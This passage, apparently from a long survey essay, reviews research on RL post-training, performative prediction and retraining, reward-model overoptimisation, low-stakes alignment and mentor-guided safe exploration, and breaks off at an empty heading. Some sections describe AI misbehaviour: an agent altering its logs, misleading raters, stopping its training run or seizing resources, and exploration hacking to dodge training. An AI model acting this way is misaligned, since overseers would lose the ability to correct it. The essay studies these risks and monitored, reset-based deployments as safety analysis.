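*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one of these benchmarks, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues conclude that training had made the model favor solutions it could already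 produce, at the expense of some others. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the current training recipe.

A model can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that the trained models then do better at every *k*. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this problem and checked some solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics questions that a base model had solved in one problem set, 24 had at least one sound solution. This is good evidence against pure luck, though it covers few questions.

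Theory gives a reason to expect a limit. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) use the largest ratio between the target policy's probability of a response and the base model's. This is concentrability for a single target policy, with the base model as the source of data. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw before a good one turns up by chance. For a simple class of policies, they prove that any algorithm must sample from the model at least about that many times, unless the rule that keeps the new policy close to the base model sets a lower ceiling. Clever exploration can greatly reduce the number of responses that need grading, but it can't avoid the computation this sampling requires.

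In controlled experiments reported in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters never produced the target text when sampled, and training with a reward for that text alone taught it nothing. A version that, after some preparation, already produced the text 42.8% of the time did learn it.

The evidence for new abilities comes largely from agents that act over several steps. The search agents in *KARL* (2026) improved at every number of attempts per problem, and they solved some held-out problems that the base model had never solved. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a smaller effect. In one category of tasks, with 64 attempts at each problem, the base agent solved 77 problems, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and an agent trained to imitate an expert on the same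 material solved 73. Reinforcement learning brought no gain on mathematics problems, which were absent from its training.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the amount of exploration needed depends on what the base model can already do. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, training amplifies them. If it has mastered every component skill but almost never combines them, training may teach it to do so. If it lacks the component skills, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, models that performed every component reliably could still fail to improve when no complete solution turned up during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough for them to start improving.

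Qu also points out that no finite number of samples can distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one. That difference may hardly matter for a safety test. If the base model shows a behaviour once in 100,000 attempts, a tester who draws 1,024 samples, the larger of the budgets that Yue and colleagues call realistic, has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A training run that draws three million samples on the same task would produce the behaviour about 30 times and could reinforce it each time. The trained model would then regularly do something that the base model could already do but that the tester had almost certainly never seen.

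Testing each component skill separately would give developers some warning. A robot that can pick locks and throws away loose paper might well unlock the study and throw away the papers inside, even if no one has seen it do both in one run. But developers can't learn from these tests whether training will combine the two skills, since in Qu's experiments it sometimes did and sometimes didn't.

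## Can retraining after each release keep up?

Even if tests on the current policy cannot show what its successor will do, developers can release the successor, record the situations it meets and retrain it on that record. The retrained model is always one release behind, because the record shows how the world responded to the previous model. Whether repeated retraining closes this gap depends on how strongly the world responds to each new model.

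*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard theory of this process. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it judges to be risky, which makes default more likely. The bank's next model learns from defaults that the previous model helped to cause.

### Retraining as a repeated step

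Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *z* for a data point, and let the loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measure how badly the model does on that point. Write 𝒟(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people are using model θ, and *R*(θ′, θ) for the average loss of a model θ′ on those data. Retraining after each release then means

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;R(\theta',\theta_t)$$

The developers release model *t*, collect the resulting data, and choose as model *t*+1 whichever model would have done best on those data. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimisation. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data collected after its release returns the same model.

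For example, suppose the cleaning robot plans each morning to clear θ baskets of clutter. The family leaves one basket on the floor whatever the robot plans, and *s* more for every basket it plans to clear, because people tidy less when they have help. The average clutter is therefore 1 + *s*θ. If the loss is the squared difference between the plan and the clutter, the best plan for the recorded data is the average clutter, so each release plans for 1 + *s*θ baskets, where θ is the previous release's plan. In the last column of the table, the family also starts hosting a playgroup, which adds ten baskets a day, once the robot plans for more than 1.6 baskets.

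| Release | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 0.5, with playgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.875 | 15 | 11.875 |
| 6 | 1.9375 | 31 | 16.9375 |
| Limit | 2 | none | 22 |

With *s* = 0.5 and no playgroup, the plan settles at two baskets. With *s* = 2, every release falls further behind than the last. The only value that would stay the same from one release to the next is −1, which is not a possible number of baskets, and each release is twice as far from it as the one before.

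### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit. The size of a move depends on how much probability has to travel, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ (no longer the discount factor of earlier formulas) is the least curvature the loss has anywhere. The smoothness β is the most the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data point move by one unit.

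The condition comes from comparing two models that differ by Δ. Their data differ by at most εΔ, so the slopes of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most βεΔ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best models for the two datasets differ by at most βεΔ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the difference between models by at most εβ/γ, and the difference shrinks if εβ/γ is below one.

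For the squared loss, γ and β are both 2, so the ratio is 1. If the clutter shifts without otherwise changing its distribution, the sensitivity is *s*, and the condition becomes *s* < 1. Retraining still converges slowly when *s* is just below 1. With *s* = 0.5, eight rounds bring the plan within 0.01 of its limit, but with *s* = 0.9 the limit is 10 and the same precision takes 66 rounds.

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which it never converges because the loss is convex but not strongly convex, because the loss isn't smooth, or because the sensitivity is too high.

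### A jump with no warning

The playgroup violates the sensitivity condition. Two robots that plan for 1.59 and 1.61 baskets are almost identical, but one faces ten more baskets than the other, so no finite ε satisfies the condition.

The developers could not learn this from the early data. The first three releases fall short by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 baskets, so anyone who estimated *s* from them would get exactly 0.5, conclude that the theorem applies, and expect the fourth release to fall short by 0.125. It falls short by 10.125, 81 times as much.

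Retraining does catch up in this example. After the jump, each release halves the remaining distance to the new limit of 22, and the twelfth release comes within 0.1 of it. But while the fourth release is in use, the robot faces a playgroup's worth of clutter with a plan for fewer than two baskets. How much that matters depends on whether anyone can undo the damage done in the meantime.

Jumps like this occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. An earlier study of Wisconsin schools found that the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. Something similar probably happens with AI agents, since an owner who decides an agent is reliable enough to make payments usually gives it access to an account all at once.

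A jump can also leave retraining with no stable model to converge to. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever.

### Stability for any response

Farina and Perdomo remove the condition on the data. Their theorem holds however the world responds to a model, including with sudden jumps, but they prove stability for a random mixture of all the releases rather than for a single model.

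The theorem depends on a quantity called regret. Add up the losses of all the releases, each on the data it met, and subtract the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. If 100 releases lost 120 in total and the best single model would have lost 100, the regret is 20. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round goes to zero over time. If μ is the mixture that picks each of *T* releases with equal probability, then, averaged over the random draws of data,

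$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')+\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}$$

In the example with 100 releases, replacing the mixture with any one model would lower the average loss on the mixture's data by at most 0.2.

In the proof, each release's data is drawn from that release's own distribution, so the differences between actual and expected losses cancel out on average, leaving only the regret per round. The result holds however the world responds to each release, because no-regret algorithms have to work even when an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model.

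Ordinary retraining qualifies only if developers retrain on all the data collected so far and then choose at random among the past releases instead of using the newest. Farina and Perdomo settle for this random mixture because a single stable model may not exist, and where one does, finding it can be computationally intractable. The algorithms they analyse also need convex losses, which neural network training doesn't provide.

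### A stable model can be the worst one

The right-hand side of the inequality evaluates every alternative θ′ on the data that the released models produced. It doesn't account for how that data would have differed if θ′ had been in use.

Suppose the robot with *s* = 2 can plan for at most 15 baskets. If the developers retrain on all the data so far, its plan rises by one basket each time, from 0 to 15, and then stays there. The family now leaves 31 baskets a day, and 16 of them remain on the floor. No smaller plan would have done better with 31 baskets, so the model is stable. But a robot that planned for no baskets would have left only one on the floor.

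Perdomo and colleagues use the term performative risk for a model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces. In this example, performative risk rises with every basket the robot plans for, so the only stable plan is the worst one allowed. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that this can happen, citing earlier work in which stable solutions maximise performative risk. They leave open which conditions would rule it out. The danger is smaller when models have little influence on the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss that varies gradually with the data, the distance between any stable model and any model with the lowest performative risk is at most a constant multiple of ε.

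A plan with the lowest performative risk can still be bad in ways the loss does not measure. With the playgroup and *s* = 0.5, the plan for 22 baskets matches the average clutter exactly, so it is both stable and optimal. But the flat is eleven times as cluttered as it would have been at two baskets, and the loss does not include that difference.

Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to a world that depends on every earlier release as well as the current one. This version also allows for permanent damage. If an early robot throws away the only copy of the manuscript in the study, the theorem still holds, because it compares all the alternatives in a study where the manuscript is already gone.

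### What retraining settles on

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks where retraining leads when a model strongly influences the outcomes it predicts. He assumes that part of every outcome, which he calls the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. In his example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform gives more prominence to videos it predicts people will watch.

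Let *q* be the stable signal for a video, *f* the model's prediction and *s* the strength of the feedback, so that the average watch time is *q* + *sf*. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, with weight *c*. Retraining then gives

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{q+s f_t}{1+c}$$

This converges whenever the size of *s* is below 1 + *c*, so a large enough penalty can control feedback of any strength.

Suppose two videos have stable signals of 1 and 2, and the first model ranks them in the wrong order, predicting 5 and 1. With *s* = 2 and *c* = 4, retraining gives predictions of 2.2 and 0.8, then 1.08 and 0.72, then 0.63 and 0.69. After three rounds the video with the higher stable signal is ahead, and the predictions eventually settle at one third and two thirds. At that point the ranking is right, but actual watch times are five times the predictions. Hardt says that retraining recovers only the direction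 of the stable signal, meaning the relative sizes of its values.

This result is reassuring for designers of a ranking system who worry that early mistakes will reinforce themselves. It is weaker as a safety result because the training signal reflects only what the designers measure. If they use watch time as a proxy for quality, retraining settles on whatever keeps people watching. Similarly, the robot scored on clear floor gets the same score whether the pages it removed were rubbish or a manuscript.

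Hardt also assumes that a new model can make situations more or less common but can't add new ones or eliminate existing ones. The study behind the locked door technically meets this condition, since the old robot very occasionally enters it. But the main results also assume that each round of training finds the exact best model for the whole distribution, and the developers' records will probably contain no visits to that room.

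Fresh data from outside the loop can help. Hardt considers a language model that trains repeatedly on a mixture of human text and its own output. If 10% of each round's data is human text, each round reduces the remaining difference between the model and the human source by 10%, so it takes 22 rounds to cut the difference to a tenth of its original size. Progress is much slower if the developers keep all the old data and add new data in the same proportions. In the long run, cutting the difference to a tenth of its current size then takes about ten billion times as many rounds as they have already done.

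### Rewarding a model for changing its inputs

In the discussion so far, the model has changed the world as a side effect. Retraining can also favour models because of how they change it. The media outlet's recommendation system, for instance, scores better when readers who are hard to predict leave, as it would if it learned to predict them better.

Krueger and colleagues tested when a learner makes its own inputs easier in this way. In their simplest test, it repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for both is best at any single step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 2, while one that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number has an error of about 1.25.

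Ordinary training almost never produced learners that made their own later inputs easier, because each update was based only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Learners now often made their later inputs easier, especially in large populations. The goal had not changed, but selection favoured learners that had done this.

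A second test shows that selection isn't always necessary. An agent repeatedly played a game against its own previous move, in which cooperating lost it half a point at that step and gained it a full point at the next. The experimenters set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should never have cooperated. With one common learning method and no population, it still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation in the agent's data. When an agent usually cooperates, most of its examples of cooperating come right after it cooperated on the previous step.

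They also simulated a news service in which showing an article increased readers' interest in similar articles, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. Tests on only the weaker recommenders would therefore have wrongly suggested that population-based training changes readers less.

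Krueger and colleagues built the feedback into these small simulations, so their results show how such behaviour can arise but provide little evidence of how common it is. Still, a company that runs several versions of a system and keeps whichever scores best after a month selects in a similar way, even if it trains each version only to predict the next click.

Context swapping, a proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from any change it has made. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations. It did not work well in the news simulation.

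### Retraining the reward model

When people's judgements provide the reward, developers can retrain the reward model as well as the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which users' feedback trains the reward model while that model trains the agent, so the feedback can cover new behaviour as the agent develops it. In the simplest version used for language models, developers collect human preferences once and then leave the reward model fixed. The policy can then learn to score highly with answers that people wouldn't like, which researchers call over-optimisation.

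Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how far repeated retraining fixes this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on such a reward. A language model with 410 million parameters answered instructions, and a much larger model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. In each of four rounds, they

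1. collected pairs of answers from the latest policy to 1,000 instructions,
2. had the large model choose the better answer in each pair,
3. trained a small reward model on these choices,
4. trained the policy on that reward model.

With a single round, the true score (the large model's rating) fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. Nats measure how much the probabilities of the policy's answers have changed. When each round restarted the policy from its original version, the true score after four rounds stayed positive even at large distances. Keeping the preference data from all the rounds worked best.

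The gap between the learned reward and the true score narrowed with each round, but by less each time. Wolf and colleagues plot this but don't give per-round figures. For most methods, the gains had largely levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method. In every round, the learned reward and the true score diverged again once the policy had moved well beyond the answers in the training data. This is the mismatch between policy *n* and policy *n*+1, since each new reward model is trained on the previous policy's answers and then scores the next policy's.

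Retraining the reward model didn't always repair the policy. When each round continued from the latest policy instead of the original one, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth. When each round started from a blend of older and newer policies, the policy improved steadily on average, but this couldn't fix the worst runs.

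Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF is a case of performative prediction, because the reward model determines the policy, and the policy determines the answers on which the reward model must perform well. They add that the sensitivity condition generally fails here. Suppose a reward model scores two plans for the robot at 0.50 and 0.51, and only the second involves clearing the study. Lowering the second score by 0.02 changes the best policy from one that always enters the study to one that never does, so a tiny change in the reward model can completely change the data.

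The experiment was favourable to retraining in several ways. The large model could score every answer, and its scores were correct by definition. The policy also stayed the same size throughout. This may matter little for tasks like theirs, since Wolf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which policy size did not affect the shape of the over-optimisation curve. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, however, larger networks failed in a way that smaller ones had not. Finally, a bad answer in Wolf and colleagues' experiment had no consequence beyond a low score, and the next round could start from the original policy.

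## When can later training repair the damage, and when can it not?

Retraining cannot change the decisions a system has already made, and how much that matters depends on the harm those decisions can do. A later release can repair the harm in the playgroup example but cannot recover the lost manuscript.

### When no small set of decisions matters much

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of a system's decisions. They care about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In such a situation, developers don't need to predict which states a more capable policy will reach. They can train on those states after the policy reaches them, and tolerate some bad behaviour until the training takes effect.

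Christiano also gives this idea a formal target, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply to an AI research agent. Let *T* be the number of decisions a system makes. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost compared with the best alternative, if every later decision is a good one. The retraining delay *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before data on its behaviour can change it. The total loss, compared with a system that always acts as its designers want, should then be at most a constant times

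$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

To see where this comes from, let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the total value to expect if the system takes action *y* at step *t* and acts well from then on. Write *y*ₜ for the action it actually takes and *y*ₜ* for the good one. Taking *y*ₜ and then acting well is the same as reaching the next step and acting well there, so *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ) equals *U*ₜ₊₁(*y*ₜ₊₁*). All the terms in between therefore cancel, and

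$$\text{total loss}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\,\right]$$

Each term is the loss on a single decision and is at most ρ. If the loss is convex, ordinary gradient training on each decision as it arrives makes a sum like this grow with the square root of *T* instead of with *T*.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions with a retraining delay of 100, and the total value at stake is 1,000,000. Ignoring constants, if ρ is 1, the bound on the loss is 1 × 100 × 100 = 10,000, or 1% of the value. If ρ is 100, the bound is 1,000,000, which is the total value, so it guarantees nothing.

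Retraining doesn't yet improve the guarantee in this example, because ten thousand decisions that each lose at most 1 can't lose more than 10,000 in total, with or without retraining. The bound is lower than this maximum only when √*T* is larger than *k*. With a million decisions and a hundred times the value at stake, the maximum loss is still 1% of that value, but the bound falls to 0.1%.

A longer deployment doesn't help if one decision can destroy everything, including all future value. Then ρ is as large as the total value at stake, and the bound is *k*√*T* times that total. In the first example this multiple is 10,000, and it grows with *T*.

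Christiano acknowledges that the square-root bound is proven only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. He argues that poor optimisation should hold back a well-behaved model about as much as a badly behaved one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This argument is heuristic, and he says he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it.

The derivation also assumes a correct measure of each decision's value, *U*ₜ. Nobody can compute this value, because a decision's effects may take years to appear. So although developers don't have to foresee new states when stakes are low, someone still has to judge what the system did in them.

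Things may go badly even when every decision is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces. An AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand the pieces. The developers would retrain on schedule, but if the reward scored each step as an improvement, retraining would reinforce the decline.

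### How capability raises the stakes

ρ depends on what a system can do from where it is. A model that drafts payments for a person to approve can waste a few minutes of that person's time, but with direct access to the account it can empty it. Developers who estimate ρ from the old policy's record will therefore tend to underestimate it for the successor, because the record leaves out situations that only the successor can reach, such as those involving manuscripts in the robot example.

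Capability can raise *k* too, because the delay is measured in decisions rather than days. An agent that works ten times as fast on the same retraining schedule makes ten times as many decisions before anyone corrects it. A thousand copies of one model can all make the same mistake in that time.

More seriously, a capable agent may be able to interfere with the retraining. Christiano's definition requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from humans. Developers can train against a failed attempt. But if an agent can alter its logs, mislead the people who rate it or stop the training run, *k* no longer has a fixed value, because the data may never change the system. Retraining then fails for every other mistake too, however small.

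Developers can try to keep ρ small by design. Buhl and colleagues sketch a deployment with two copies of a model inside an AI company:

- One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. The company logs and monitors these conversations.
- The other copy does research in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, in which it replaces one to two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

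Both copies keep training while in use, and neither gets questions that involve value judgements. Regular resets limit how many coordinated actions the agent can take.

This is a sensible way to make the low-stakes assumption true instead of hoping that it is. But it works by limiting what the system can do, and the system's results still leave the datacentre. Wiping the machines can't undo what the developers have already done because they believed a false paper. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the system is not extremely superhuman, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety along these lines. Part of what is missing is evidence against exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviour so that training will not reinforce it. Such a model could go through any number of retraining rounds without learning what the developers wanted to teach it.

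### The price of trying everything

Outside the low-stakes setting, an agent has to avoid some mistakes the first time. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this requirement conflicts with a standard goal of learning theory.

The goal is asymptotic optimality, which an agent has if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. This standard is undemanding because it ignores rewards the agent can no longer reach. If the agent falls into a trap where every action earns nothing, all its actions are equally good, so it counts as optimal from then on. A model can be performatively stable after the manuscript is gone for much the same reason.

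The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the No Heaven Assumption. Suppose an agent has tried some risky behaviour ten times and decides never to try it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt is not optimal in that environment, and an agent with the guarantee has to be optimal in every computable environment. It must therefore try again, and the same reasoning applies after every later attempt.

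Now suppose that each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε. The chance of surviving *N* attempts is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

which goes to zero as *N* grows. With ε at 1%, it falls below 1% after 459 attempts. The agent can escape only if opportunities for destruction stop coming up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call such an agent incapacitated. They concede that the word would be silly for a chess program, which can't destroy itself anyway, but they point out that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its capacity before no action of its could destroy it. One of these two outcomes happens with probability 1.

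Engineers don't normally require optimality in every computable environment, and an agent without that guarantee can stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a Bayesian agent (one that updates probabilities over possible environments) can get a reward of 0.5 at every step. A second action gives no reward at first, but might start giving 1 at some unknown time. After trying the second action at step 100 and getting nothing, the agent assigns a probability of only 1 in 103 to it ever giving a reward. The agent would expect to lose more reward than it gained by trying again, so it never does.

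That seems reasonable, so the theorem does not predict that capable agents will destroy themselves. It does rule out covering new states by letting the agent try every option to see where it leads. The agent has to leave some options untried, and it needs another way of knowing which ones. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose having a mentor do the exploring. Their agent hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control.

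### Multiplying the chances of survival

Most learning theory adds up rewards, which allows good steps to make up for bad ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell multiply instead. In their model, the payoff μₜ at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding it altogether is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where *x*ₜ is the situation and *y*ₜ the action. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has an average payoff of 0.999, which looks excellent. After 10,000 steps, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005. To have a 99% chance over the same period, it would need a risk of about one in a million per step.

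Driving the average error rate to zero is therefore not enough. Suppose an agent makes √*T* mistakes in *T* steps, so its error rate shrinks toward zero as *T* grows. In 10,000 steps it makes 100 mistakes, and if each has a 10% chance of being fatal, the agent survives about once in 38,000 runs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want the gap between the agent's total risk and a mentor's to go to zero as *T* grows.

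The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life we observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only by asking the mentor what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In a numerical example of their construction, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of the agent's two actions is completely safe, while the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help in the next.

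The agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections it asks no question and can only guess. About 450,000 of its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. No single choice is particularly dangerous, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The mentor would have avoided it every time.

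Of course, few real tasks are this patternless. If the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm for which both the extra risk and the share of steps with a question go to zero. At each step it works roughly as follows:

1. It holds a weight for each candidate policy. At random steps it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
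2. Otherwise it draws a candidate according to the weights and notes the action that candidate proposes.
3. It measures how far the present situation is from the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took that action.
4. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

The reweighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how costly each one can be.

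For the check to work, Plaut, Zhu and Russell need an assumption they call local generalisation. Let π^m be the mentor's policy, and let *x* and *x*′ be two situations. The assumption is that, for some constant *L*,

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

In other words, if the mentor's action was safe in a similar situation, it is nearly as safe in the current one. If *L* is 1 and the nearest relevant example is 0.01 away, copying the mentor's action from that example adds at most one percentage point of risk.

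On entering the study, a robot of this kind would see that the room looks unlike any where its owner had told it to clear the floor. It would ask before touching the pages, and one answer might be enough for the whole room. The guarantee doesn't require data on the new state in advance, so no earlier robot would need to have been inside. That is a considerable advantage over every method that learns from the agent's own mistakes.

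### Learning without resets

An agent that avoids catastrophe but achieves nothing else is not much use. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states, no resets and some irreversible steps.

A problem called Heaven or Hell illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. If it tries one, it may end up in Hell, and if it refuses to try either, it may miss Heaven. No algorithm can do well on this problem without help or some further assumption.

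Their measure of success accounts for this by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state, running each separately for *T* steps, and comparing their total rewards. If the mentor chooses Heaven and the agent chooses Hell, the agent is behind at every step after the first. Under asymptotic optimality, the same agent would count as a success.

The proof splits the agent's shortfall into two parts: the agent may act worse than the mentor would have in the states it visits, and it may reach worse states than the mentor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues bound the second part by showing that an agent which reliably avoids catastrophe, as the earlier model defines it, can't drift far from the states the mentor would have reached. The total shortfall in reward is then at most *T* + 1 times the total extra risk in that model. Since the extra risk goes to zero as *T* grows, so does the average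 shortfall per step.

This is a real advance, and they believe it is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states. But progress can be extraordinarily slow. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a state, the bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

With *n* = 1 and constants ignored, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question falls to 1% after a hundred million steps. With *n* = 10, that takes 10⁴⁴ steps. These are upper limits, and an agent might need far fewer questions, especially if it starts with a good set of recorded examples. But a robot's camera image takes many more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

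### When there is nobody to ask

A company with millions of agents may not have a person available for each. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain from acting, which earns zero. Committing means following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well in one familiar situation, and its reward can't change by more than *L* for each unit of distance from there.

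Some caution is provably unavoidable. If inputs are sometimes so extreme that their average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected loss. Ordinary algorithms for this type of problem begin by trying every action at least once.

Caution can also fail when every input is far from experience. Suppose there are 10,000 steps, *L* is 1, and every input lies 10,000 units from the familiar situation. The agent might be in a good world, where committing always earns 1, or a bad one, where committing always loses 9,999. The agent can't learn which by abstaining. If it never commits, it gives up 10,000 in the good world, but if it commits even once, it loses at least 9,999 in the bad one. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee a small average loss when all inputs are this far from experience.

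That is an extreme version of what happens when developers give a new model abilities that take it straight into unfamiliar states. The model can be safe there by doing nothing, but then its new abilities are useless, and whoever paid for them will probably want it to act.

The outlook is better when inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a region around the familiar situation, abstains outside it, and divides the inside into small cells. In each cell it commits until there is evidence that doing so is harmful. For a run of 10,000 steps, the region has a radius of about 9, so if *L* is 1, a single mistake causes a loss of at most about 9 or 10, which the agent can tolerate. As runs get longer, the region grows and the average loss per step goes to zero.

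Liaw and Plaut assume a fixed distribution, which is a strong condition because a more capable policy changes the distribution by acting. Their model also has no permanent traps. They acknowledge that any given loss stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough, which isn't true of a lost manuscript. They also assume that abstaining is always safe, which may hold for a cleaning robot that can stop where it is but not for a car in the fast lane.

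### Can the agent tell that a state is new?

Local generalisation is plausible in many settings, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues defend it. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably mean much the same risk of cancer. They argue that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the two images would place them far apart. The agent only needs to measure how far the present state is from earlier ones, and doesn't need to know the description itself.

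This reply preserves the assumption but makes similarity much harder to measure. Junk mail in the hall and a manuscript page in the study are both white paper with black print. A robot that measures similarity by appearance will classify the page as familiar and throw it away without asking. For the robot to recognise the page as different, its measure must already reflect that some printed paper is precious, which is very close to what the designers wanted the mentor to teach it.

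The algorithm computes these distances perfectly. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and they call building one a major open problem. The theory also cannot do without the assumption. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that if any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent must make no mistakes, and no algorithm can achieve that while asking few questions, even when the mentor's policy is otherwise learnable.

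A capable agent may also reach dangerous states through a series of familiar ones. For example, each small payment it makes may resemble a hundred earlier payments, but together they use up the money that someone needed for rent. The theory covers this case only if the state description includes the running total, so designers have to know that the total matters.

### What a mentor has to know

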